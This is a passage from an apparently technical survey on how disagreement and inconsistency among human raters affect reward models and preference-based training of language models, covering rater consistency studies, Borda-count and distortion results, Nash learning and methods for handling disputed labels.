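- Swapping the order of two responses can reveal raters who take shortcuts.
- Asking about several items that involve the same value can show whether someone holds a coherent position on it.

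None of these tests can detect that a rater consistently interprets "helpful" in an unusual way, so developers can interview raters about how they applied the instructions. They can also use differential item functioning, a statistical method that checks whether people from different groups answer a particular item differently even when their answers are otherwise similar.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people talk to language models about topics of their choice and rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched the dataset for repeat ratings and found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and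 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers couldn't think of a preference that would explain this range, so they called it a non-attitude. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another. When a response that only repeated the user's question got scores of 47 and 1, they took this as a sign that the rater hadn't read it the first time.

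These examples show that the problem exists, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how often non-attitudes occur, because they selected all 44 cases for their conflicting scores. The classification also depends on their own view of which subjects people can care about. They report that all 18 conflicts over generic content such as greetings were non-attitudes, but generic content was one of their reasons for choosing that label, so the pattern is weak evidence for the categories.

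It is also unclear how many of the 44 were separate occasions. According to Kirk and colleagues, the first turn of each conversation showed responses from up to four different models, and every later turn showed two responses sampled from the highest-rated model. If the two were identical, a rater would have scored the same text twice on one screen. This may have happened when someone thanked the model for its advice and gave its "You're welcome!" reply both 100 and 50, since people usually give thanks after the first turn. Different scores would then suggest carelessness, or a feeling that two responses ought to get different scores, rather than a change of mind over time. The three greeting scores must come from at least two turns, since no turn could show one model's reply three times.

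### Similar prompts and flipped harm labels

The broader measures of inconsistency have a different weakness, because they compare items that are similar but not identical. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues counted 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) as inconsistent. Only 65 of the 136 had identical responses, so the rater may have had good reason to score the other 71 differently.

They also used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared seven pairs of similar prompts and found gaps of at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases (36%). But they judged that in four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps came from raters who correctly gave the more harmful prompt a much higher score, so the 36% can't be an estimate of how often raters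 contradict themselves.

The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give better evidence. In 16.7% of these cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the equivalence is debatable. In a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, one includes the condition "without exploiting them", while the other is a request for detailed steps. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers treat an explicit safety purpose as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful.

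In another calculation, the researchers measured how much each rater's scores varied across the prompts within each harm theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores and counted raters with low ratios as consistent. The consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the inconsistent half. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

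This measure compares a rater's scores for different prompts on the same theme, without asking any question twice. A theme can contain both mild and extreme prompts, which a careful rater should score differently. A rater who scores five self-harm prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 will tend to look less consistent than one who scores them all 90.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an appendix, the researchers report that 17 labels flipped when only the consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 flipped when only the inconsistent half voted. If the 18.6% figure counts only the 17 flips, it refers to about 91 prompts. If it counts all 28, it refers to about 150 prompts, and removing inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the labels. In either case, the filter removed half the raters, not just a few extreme ones.

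Most importantly, filtering out inconsistent raters can change a label without correcting it. The consistent half were stricter, so relying on them pushes borderline prompts towards "harmful". This may improve the data if the more permissive raters weren't paying attention, but if they had thought about it and believed that few requests for information are harmful, the filter removes their view. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves a reward model. Their analysis also suggests looking at topics before removing raters. After they accounted for personal traits, differences between raters explained about 11% of the remaining variation in the inconsistency ratio, while differences between harm themes explained about half.

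### The authors' replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a reward model that allows for different amounts of noise from different raters is not enough, because the four types of disagreement need different treatment. A developer can give less weight to a non-attitude, but has to fix the questions if their wording is driving the answers. This is a good reason to look for the causes of disagreement, even for someone who doubts the flipped-label result.

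The researchers argue that some inconsistencies are systematic, in response to another objection, that inconsistencies average out over enough raters. The reactor prompts support their argument. The average rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, and extra raters would not necessarily remove that gap. The averages for the other two equivalent pairs were almost identical, so wording can bias a large dataset but didn't do so every time.

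The researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently. This makes inattention, a simpler explanation, less likely to account for all of them, though passing a few checks doesn't prove that someone read every response.

In their example, a project pays 50 cents each for 10,000 judgements, so repeating 5% of them would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is only enough for a rough screen, because with 20 repeats a measured self-agreement of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. They estimate that adding reworded items to the repeats raises the extra cost to 15–25%, and that full validation with interviews adds at least 50%.

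They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across feedback datasets or how much they affect trained models. Their evidence justifies paying for repeat ratings, but not assuming that most disagreement is uninformative.

### Culture and background

The ten causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* concern the prompts and responses, not the raters. Its raters were all fluent in English, and those who worked on HelpSteer2 all lived in the United States. Finding out how culture affects ratings would take a wider range of raters and some information about them.

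Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. They largely agreed on factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings varied widely on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54. But these ratings were only weakly related to the reasons people later gave for choosing a model in a conversation. Surveying raters' principles is therefore a poor substitute for asking why they preferred a particular response.

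PRISM's participants also chose their own topics, and Kirk and colleagues found that some topics were more common among certain groups. If one group gives lower ratings, its members may be harder to please or may have asked harder questions. For a fair comparison, people from different backgrounds must judge the same material.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three of the responses were written to reflect different values, with one from each end of a scale and one balanced. Most of the prompts used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing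 economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression.

Preferences varied widely within every country. Most people's choices were close to balanced on average, but a substantial number leaned clearly in each direction. Some of this spread could be chance, because each person's position on a scale came from only about seven choices if the prompts were divided evenly among the scales. Someone choosing at random would typically end up about 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. Having the same people repeat their judgements would show how much of the variation lasts.

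The study also found that ordinary feedback can hide differences in values. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their responses leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Suppose someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every available reply is secular, raters can agree on the best one without revealing this difference.

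To expose such differences, the researchers asked one model to write four responses that represented diverse values, which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. The dataset is unusually useful for investigating why raters disagree because at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses and 44% of the judgements include a written explanation.

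Lasting differences between raters also appear in judgements of harm. *PluriHarms* reports that how harmful a prompt seems depends on both its content and the rater's characteristics, and that predictions tailored to individuals are more accurate than predictions based on consensus. Tailoring could not improve accuracy if all the disagreement were random. But the study covers only English-speaking raters in the United States, who judged prompts without responses, so it can't show how harm judgements differ between countries or how people would judge a model's answer.

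Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that demographic labels don't explain why someone holds a view and that people within a group can differ substantially. If French and Indian raters disagree on average, a developer still has to find out whether they hold different values, understood the instructions differently or read a translation that changed the meaning.

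### From symptom to next test

The same disagreement can have several causes, so the table gives a first explanation to test for each symptom.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A rater gives a high score to an obvious failure | Slip or inattention | Show the item again without the earlier score, and check whether the rating form invites mistakes |
| Raters describe the user's request differently | Unclear prompt | Add the missing detail and ask the same raters again |
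| Raters split over length or format, and each repeats the same choice later | Lasting difference in taste | Edit one response to remove that difference and see whether the split closes |
| A rater takes the same side on several related moral or political prompts | Difference in values | Add prompts on the same issue, and compare people within groups as well as between them |
| Raters are consistent but explain "helpful" in different ways | Different readings of the instructions | Interview some raters, then ask about each quality separately |
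| A rater's answer changes with the wording | Constructed preference | Try several equivalent wordings and see whether the average changes too |
| A rater's answers change between identical repeats, with no clear pattern | No settled preference | Offer a "no preference" option and repeat the items on another day |
| Almost everyone agrees on prompts that involve values | Real consensus, or responses that are too similar | Collect new comparisons with responses that express different values |

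## Working out what a reward model learns from raters who disagree

Careless clicks and firm minority opinions look the same in a single round of comparisons, but they affect the reward model differently. Careless clicks mostly shrink the gaps between responses' scores, and more data can make up for them. Lasting differences of opinion can make the model score the wrong response highest, no matter how much data the developer collects.

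### Random mistakes

Suppose attentive raters would prefer A to B 90% of the time, but careless clicks flip 20% of all labels at random. A's recorded win rate is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The Bradley-Terry score gap falls from log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A still has the higher score, but a policy trained with a penalty weight of 1 from equal starting odds will produce A and B at odds of about 2.8 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

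The main drawback of the flips is that a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to distinguish A's lead from chance with the same confidence. The flips cut that lead over an even split from 40 percentage points to 24, and they shrink every other lead in the same proportion. Large score gaps also shrink more than small ones, because no recorded win rate can exceed 80%. A 99% win rate becomes 79%, which cuts the score gap from 4.60 to 1.35, not far above the 1.05 for the 90% case.

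This reassuring result depends on mistakes being equally common on every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a mistake as depending on the content of the pair, which is more realistic if some answers are harder to judge. Suppose that, without mistakes, response A would beat B 60% of the time, B would beat C 86% and A would beat C 90%. A reward model can fit all three rates with one score per response. Now suppose A and C are both long and technical, and raters get 35% of comparisons between them backwards but make no other mistakes. A then beats C only 62% of the time. This makes A's average win rate 61% and B's 63%, so a reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison will rank B above A, even though A still beats B 60% of the time.

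*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses this problem in general. Inattention that is equal on every pair only rescales the scores that attentive raters would produce, but inattention that varies between pairs can reverse the ranking. The paper also gives a test for whether any single set of scores can fit the data. The logarithms of the odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A must add up to zero, and the same must hold for every such loop. In the example, the total is zero before the mistakes and about 1.7 after them.

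Data can pass this test and still mislead. If inattentive raters fall back on a habit, such as choosing the more concise answer, their choices can fit the formula perfectly, and the habit becomes part of the score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that developers can also meet the condition by design if they take preferred responses from a "good" generator and rejected ones from a "bad" one. Such data will fit a single score whether or not people agree.

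### A strong minority and a mild majority

Lasting differences between raters cause problems even if no rater makes a mistake. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

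Suppose answer A explains the grant and answer B covers something else. 80% of users prefer B by 0.1 on a common scale of value, and 20% prefer A by 1.0. A is better on average, by 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. But if everyone picks the answer they value more, B wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores B log 4, or 1.39, higher than A.

Policy training then magnifies the error. If both responses start out equally likely, a penalty weight of 1 makes the policy favour B by 4 to 1. Because the score gap is divided by the penalty weight, a weight of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power, or about a million to one. Low-income students would almost never hear about the grant, even though the data recorded their preferences correctly.

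The gap of 1.39 depends only on the 80–20 split, so it is the same whether the majority preferred B by 0.001 or by 10. This is also why reward models can give firm scores to pairs that raters disagree about, as Zhang and colleagues found.

Oddly, less reliable raters would have produced a better result. Suppose each person follows a Bradley-Terry formula of their own:

P(person chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

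Here β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 1, the majority, who mildly prefer B, choose it only 52% of the time, while the minority, who strongly prefer A, choose it 73% of the time. A therefore wins 52.6% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. At β = 5 the comparisons split almost evenly, and at β = 10 B wins 58%. People with strong preferences choose against them less often, so the rate of such choices shows how strongly people feel, unless everyone always chooses the answer they value more.

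### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model. In the grant example it is the user's income. It can also be the date, the instructions the rater was following, or a passing error of judgement.

They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average rate at which each response beats the others. The measure is named after an 18th-century voting rule. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on scoring tournaments.

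The proof comes from the condition for the best fit. For each response a, training adjusts the score until

average over c of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_c))) = average over c of P(a preferred to c)

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for a, and the right side is its actual average win rate. If the prediction were too low, raising r_a would reduce the training loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the response with the higher actual average gets the higher score. Equally common flips don't change this order because they pull every average win rate towards 50% in the same proportion.

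Another way to calculate a response's Borda count is to find, for each rater, the share of responses that the rater values less, then average those shares across raters. A rater's favourite therefore counts the same whether the rater loves it or barely prefers it to the next best. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ignoring how strongly raters feel can be an advantage, since it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

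The researchers prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if the differences between raters act like random noise that has the same spread for every response and is independent between responses. Ordinary variation in taste might come close to this. The grant example doesn't, because income affects the value of one answer far more than the other. The researchers also prove that no method can recover the ranking by average value in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

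### How a third answer changes the winner

With three responses, the Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. If 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the majority's choice is A but the Borda winner is B.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

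A beats each rival by a majority, but B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model puts B 0.31 points above A, so the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. If the developer removes C, which nobody ranked first, A leads B by 0.41 points, even though nobody's opinion of A and B has changed. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the policy would favour B over A by 21 to 1 with C in the data, and A over B by 58 to 1 without it.

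B may be a reasonable choice, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of raters put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring compromise responses that no group strongly objects to, and report the classic criticism that this can reward bland answers over distinctive ones. But if the 60% care much more than the 40%, A can also have the highest average value. The reward model then scores B above A even though A is better by both majority preference and average value.

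The scores also depend on how often each response appears in the comparisons. When a developer samples both responses at random from a policy, each rival counts in proportion to how often the policy generates it. In this example, B gets the higher score only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses. The same raters could therefore produce a reward model that scores B higher early in training, when the policy often generates C, and one that scores A higher later. Choosing pairs deliberately also changes how much each rival counts. Liu and colleagues describe methods that save money by selecting the most informative comparisons, which tend to be those with uncertain outcomes. A response compared mostly with close competitors will have a different average win rate from one that is also compared with weak answers.

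Paraphrases have a similar effect. A wins if the policy writes C in 10% of its responses, but B wins if the policy writes three versions of C at 10% each. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, though the developer has to choose how to measure similarity between responses.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the rule again. The reward model then ranks responses by how many rivals each beats by a majority, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule, and A comes first. But A now wins every comparison in the data, so a 60–40 split looks unanimous, and only regularisation or the end of training stops the score gap from growing. Majority voting, which developers often treat as a way to remove noise, here also changes which answer the policy learns to give.

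Real reward models calculate scores from shared parameters instead of setting each response's score independently. This lets them score new responses, but fitting one comparison can worsen the fit to another. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when a reward model scores responses by adding up weighted features, the fitted scores can rank response A below response B even when every rater prefers A. The Borda theorem would rule this out, so the theorem is best read as a description of what training aims for, not an exact prediction of a particular model's scores.

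### The incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the three-response example, the 60% who want A lose because they honestly say B is better than C. If a little over a third of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would drop below 60% and A would win.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a condition for removing this incentive. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a policy they like better by reporting false preferences, whatever the other raters report. The definition covers raters who answer throughout as if they held different preferences. Repeating items wouldn't expose these raters, because their false answers would be consistent. The definition doesn't cover raters who flip individual labels after seeing them.

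To lie successfully, a rater must also care about the final policy and guess what others will say. Paid raters working through unrelated prompts rarely have a reason to try. The risk is greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, who can see how the model behaves and may organise to change it.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which Zhang and colleagues later extended to ties and correlated opinions and tested on disputed pairs. One version models each response's scores as a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ. Another assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. In both, the spread represents the effect of hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it may remain as the dataset grows.

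The researchers tested the theory on invented options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their number. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability, so their average value was still their number. Ordinary reward learning closely followed the Borda count, which ranks an option worth 0.9 on average level with one worth 0.4. The new method correctly gave the options from 0.8 upwards a wide spread of possible values.

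The more realistic test used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, in which raters chose the more helpful response in one half and the less harmful response in the other. When a reward model is trained on both halves, the training data doesn't include which criterion the rater used, so the criterion is hidden context. The researchers tested each model on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is how often the model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often it agreed with raters about ordinary prompts.

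| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

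The cautious versions rank each response by the 1st percentile of its reward distribution instead of the mean. For the normal version, that is μ − 2.33σ, where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 scores −1.5, so it ranks below a safe refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores −0.2.

Predicting a range didn't help by itself. Judged by their means, both new models preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary reward model did. The improvement came from the cautious rule, and the researchers measured it on ready-made pairs of responses without training a policy. The same rule could cause harm elsewhere, because it marks down any response that divides people. If information about the Pell Grant is very valuable to a few users and useless to the rest, its scores will vary widely,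 and a cautious reward model may teach a policy to leave it out.

The method did better at detecting that something was missing. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that the responses explained. With the mean-and-spread model, this share was 0.89 on the helpful half of the data and 0.77 on the harmless half, but only 0.53 on the combined data. The share dropped in the same way with the score-level model. A developer who mixes two sources of feedback can use such a drop as a warning, although two opposed sets of instructions are a much clearer case than subtle differences in taste.

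### How much average value training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad these errors can get. They assume that each person gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula, with the same β for everyone. The distortion of a training method is

distortion = best average value any policy could achieve / average value of the trained policy

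for the worst possible population and unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that the trained policy may deliver only half the value it could have. In the grant example, suppose the minority values A at 1 and B at 0, while the majority values B at 0.1 and A at 0. A then has an average value of 0.20 and B has 0.08, so a policy that always gives B falls short by a factor of 2.5.

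Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population like this one. When β is 4.6, a person has a 1% chance of choosing a response worth 0 over one worth 1. 2.3% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.7% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. The data would look the same if any other response were in A's position, so no method can do better than picking at random. With many responses, it will almost always miss A, which has an average value of 0.023 against 0.0098 for the others.

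The ratio of those two values is 2.34, and the general formula is

smallest possible distortion = (β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

The formula follows from the curve of the Bradley-Terry function. At β = 4.6, a difference in value of 0.01 moves the chance of winning by about 1.15 percentage points, but a difference of 1.0, a hundred times larger, moves it by only 49 points. Strong preferences therefore count for less than half as much per unit of value as weak ones. This imbalance gets worse as people choose more reliably, and for large β the smallest possible distortion is about β/2.

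If the policy doesn't have to stay near its starting point, standard RLHF selects the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the formula above, or 5.5 at β = 4.6. If the policy does have to stay near its starting point, distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer also chooses which responses to pair, instead of sampling each one independently, distortion can be unbounded. DPO has the same bounds because it leads to the same policy in this setting.

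The limit can make training favour a response that people value less on average. With β still at 4.6, suppose 95% of people value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while 5% value B at 1 and the others at 0. C wins most comparisons with either A or B, but B beats C 5.9% of the time and A beats C only 5.1% of the time, because the 5% strongly prefer B. If C appears about a hundred times as often as A or B, these comparisons dominate the data and the reward model scores B above A. That would hardly matter if the policy could switch to C. But if the starting policy almost never writes C, the limit leaves only A and B to choose between, and training moves the policy towards B, which has about a quarter of A's average value.

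The example relies on comparing responses that the policy rarely generates. When the compared responses come from the starting policy, as they often do in practice, Gölz and colleagues have no exponential result and leave the question open.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can avoid the Borda count by not giving responses individual scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, the developer first trains a model that reads two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) explains. Training then becomes a game between two policies:

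choose the policy that maximises its lowest win rate against any rival policy

In practice, the policy plays against versions of itself. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), the solution, a Nash equilibrium, has a win rate of at least half against any other policy that gives a single response.

In the three-response example, Nash learning selects A because a majority of raters prefer it to each of the others, and removing C would not change that. Sometimes no response beats all the others. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Nash learning then gives each response a third of the time. Munos and colleagues argue from this that the method can produce more varied answers than training on a single score.

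Nash learning achieves the smallest possible distortion, about β/2, with or without a limit on how far the policy can move. In Gölz and colleagues' proof, its advantage comes from the Nash policy winning at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average value. Converting that win rate into value introduces one factor of the formula. The Borda winner only does well on average against the whole pool of responses, so the proof for RLHF has to compare it with the best response indirectly, through that pool, which introduces the factor twice.

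Nash learning still doesn't protect minorities. In the grant example it would choose B every time, because 80% of users prefer B. If 51% prefer one answer to all others, Nash learning without a penalty will never give the other 49% what they want. It also isn't fully robust to paraphrases. Exact copies of a response don't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can, however similar they are.

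The bounds also describe worst-case populations of raters, not typical ones. They apply to one prompt at a time, with unlimited data and perfect training, and they assume that one person's value of 0.5 is worth the same as another's. A developer can't conclude from them that RLHF is losing four-fifths of the possible value on a real dataset, but they do show that a reward model's high accuracy on held-out comparisons is no evidence that the policy serves people well on average.

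### Recovering the strength of preference

The problem is missing information about how much people care, and several recent papers examine what extra data would supply it. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of rater in a population, if the raters' preferences have a simple enough structure.

Another option is to ask the same person the same question repeatedly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies this for ranking language models by their average value to users. A rater who chooses A in four of five repeats probably has a weaker preference than one who chooses it every time. The obvious method estimates each person's preference from their repeats, caps it at the largest possible value, and averages the results. The cap biases the average because it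 can make the method underestimate the strongest preferences but never overestimate them, and this error shrinks slowly with more repeats. Separating two models whose average values differ by Δ may require a number of repeats per person proportional to 1/Δ².

A small change to the formula fixes this. If A wins W of d repeats, the usual estimate of the preference is log(W / (d − W)), divided by β. Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithm with H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. Four wins out of five then count as 1.08 instead of 1.39, and five out of five count as 2.28 instead of infinity. The bias shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, so the number needed grows only with log(1/Δ). For a difference Δ of 0.01, that factor is about 5 instead of 10,000. They prove that no method can improve on this growth rate in the worst case, although a version that randomly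 varies the number of repeats needs only a constant number on average.

Even a few repeats would be a big change from current practice. In one early LMArena dataset that Aiyer and Shao cite, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. The method also assumes that the developer knows β and that each repeat is an independent choice. A rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have an overwhelming preference.

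In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use the time people take to choose, which takes almost no effort to record. In their model, which comes from psychology, evidence for each option builds up at random until it reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger, so quick choices tend to reflect strong preferences. If the developer ignores the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The researchers prove that an average of the choices, weighted using the times, converges on the population's average preference, even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice.

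The method worked on simulated data and on an experiment in which people chose between payments at different dates, while the error of a method that used only the choices levelled off above zero. But comparing two long answers takes much more reading than comparing two payments, so a slow choice may only mean that the answers were long. The main version also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide, so a hasty rater would appear to have strong preferences. The researchers suggest adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets for language models don't include response times, so nobody can yet test the method on them.

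Knowing something about users can help even without measuring how strong their preferences are. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that can answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. With enough data, it achieves the β/2-type bound for every group at once, even overlapping ones, and still needs only one comparison per person. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the policy is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, so they could measure the lost value directly. Average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are far below what the theory allows, but the test had only four options. The method also works only if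 the developer has named the relevant groups in advance and knows who belongs to them.

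## Choosing how to train on disputed feedback

A developer's options for handling disputed feedback depend mainly on what the dataset records. If several people judged each pair, the developer can drop the disputed pairs or train on the share of votes each response received. Weighting raters requires knowing who cast each vote, and balancing groups requires knowing which group each rater belongs to. Giving different people different answers also requires information about the users of the finished model. The methods that need more information cost more, and most tests of them so far have used simulated raters.

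### Dropping or down-weighting disputed pairs

The simplest treatment is to delete the pairs on which raters disagree, as in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from OpenAI's summarisation data: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a mix matching the original data's range of agreement, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four on 1,267 other comparisons. The mixed set gave the highest accuracy and the low-agreement set clearly the lowest. They then used the reward models to train a small summariser, and the mixed set again gave the best results, measured by word overlap with reference summaries.

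The reward model trained on the high-agreement set matched expert ratings of factual consistency better than the one trained on the mixed set (a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35), but it did worse on relevance (0.51 against 0.74). Raters agree most readily when one summary is plainly worse, so a model trained only on such pairs may learn little about finer differences. The accuracy test favoured the mixed set, though, because the test comparisons were a random sample and so had a similar range of agreement to that set.

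A developer with only one label per pair can estimate how disputed each pair would be. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model vote ten times on each training pair and turned the votes into a margin, m. It is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for eight to two and 0 for an even split. The training loss becomes

loss = log(1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser − m)))

so training asks for a wider gap on the clear pairs. On 106 test pairs with more than one good answer, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimates of how ten others would vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 pairs with a single right answer it stayed at 0.80. The gain could be chance in so small a test, and the method relies on a language model to guess where people disagree.

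Deleting disputed pairs can remove a minority's preferences from the training data. In the Pell Grant example, the 80–20 split would always look disputed, so a filter would delete the evidence that anyone wants to hear about the grant. Ghafouri and colleagues propose separating variation caused by raters contradicting themselves from variation between raters who each answer consistently. A filter that removed only self-contradiction would keep the Pell Grant comparison, but it would require the same raters to judge the same pair more than once.

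### Keeping every vote

If seven of ten raters prefer A, a developer can train on the vote share instead of recording a win for A:

loss = −0.7 × log P(A preferred to B) − 0.3 × log P(B preferred to A)

The loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 70% chance that A is preferred. The policy therefore still favours A, overwhelmingly if the penalty for moving away from its starting point has a small weight. Keeping the votes does little for the minority unless training also keeps the policy close to that starting point.

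A developer who has the raw votes can also train on each one separately, which has the same expected loss as training on their average. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found that this worked better than averaging when each image in a labelling dataset had only a few votes. The two approaches did equally well when each image had many votes.

Some of the benefit of training on raters' individual votes may be available without retraining. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, a 2026 paper on rating the severity of cyberbullying, started with a model trained on majority labels. When the model predicted how five raters would split, its Brier score, a squared-error measure, was 0.294. Adjusting its overconfident probabilities, using only the majority labels, cut this to 0.164. Training on the votes cut it to 0.137. Even a perfect model would have had some error because five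 votes are a small sample. Of the original model's error above that minimum, the adjustment removed 58% and training on the votes removed 70%.

A model with better probabilities still usually picks the majority's answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three hate-speech classifiers, and the one trained on vote shares did not perform significantly better than the one trained on majority labels on any group of disputed posts. About 70% of all three models' predictions on disputed posts matched the majority. This result is partly expected, because a classifier that must give one label will usually give the larger group's, but a policy that must give one answer has the same problem.

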